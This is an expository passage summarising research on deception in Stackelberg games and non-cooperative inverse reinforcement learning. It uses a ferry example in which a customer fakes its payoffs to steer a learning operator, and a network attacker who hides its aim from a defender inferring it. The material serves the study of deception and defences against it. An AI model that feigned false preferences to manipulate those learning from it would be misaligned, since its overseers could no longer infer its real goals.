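We can retell a small example from *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) with a ferry. The operator decides how often to charge a fare, and a customer who knows this frequency chooses between the ferry and driving round. The operator earns 1 if the customer takes the ferry and pays. The customer gets 1 from a free crossing, 0 from a paid one and 0.2 from driving.

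An honest customer takes the ferry as long as at least 20 percent of crossings are free. Once the operator learns this, it charges 80 percent of the time, earning 0.8 on average and leaving the customer 0.2. The customer could instead act as if driving were worth 0.9 and refuse the ferry unless at least 90 percent of crossings are free. The operator would then charge only 10 percent of the time, earning 0.1 on average and leaving the customer 0.9.

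*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) restricts the follower to imitating one of a given set of types. Birmpas and colleagues allow any fake payoffs and show that the follower can compute the best ones efficiently. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least what the leader could guarantee itself against the worst possible responses. The ferry operator can't guarantee itself anything, since the customer can always drive.

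A learner that expects deception can model it as part of the game. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models a zero-sum game between a network attacker and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim. The attacker knows that the defender is trying to infer it.

The defender can't just apply Bayes' rule, because that requires knowing the attacker's strategy. Suppose thieves and saboteurs are equally common, and that thieves enter through the payment server 90 percent of the time and saboteurs 10 percent. An attacker who enters there is a thief with probability 0.9. If saboteurs start entering there half the time to disguise their aim, the probability drops to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the defender solve a second, related game. In that game, the defender keeps one number for each possible aim and updates these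 numbers using only the attacker's actions and the network's state.

On random networks with six to ten nodes, attackers earned less against this defender than against one whose strategy came from earlier multi-agent methods that learn from equilibrium demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker must eventually go after what it wants, which reveals its aim. The ferry customer can keep up the deception indefinitely. The customer truly wants to take a nearly free ferry, and a customer with the fake payoffs would take it too, so the operator never sees anything that contradicts those payoffs.
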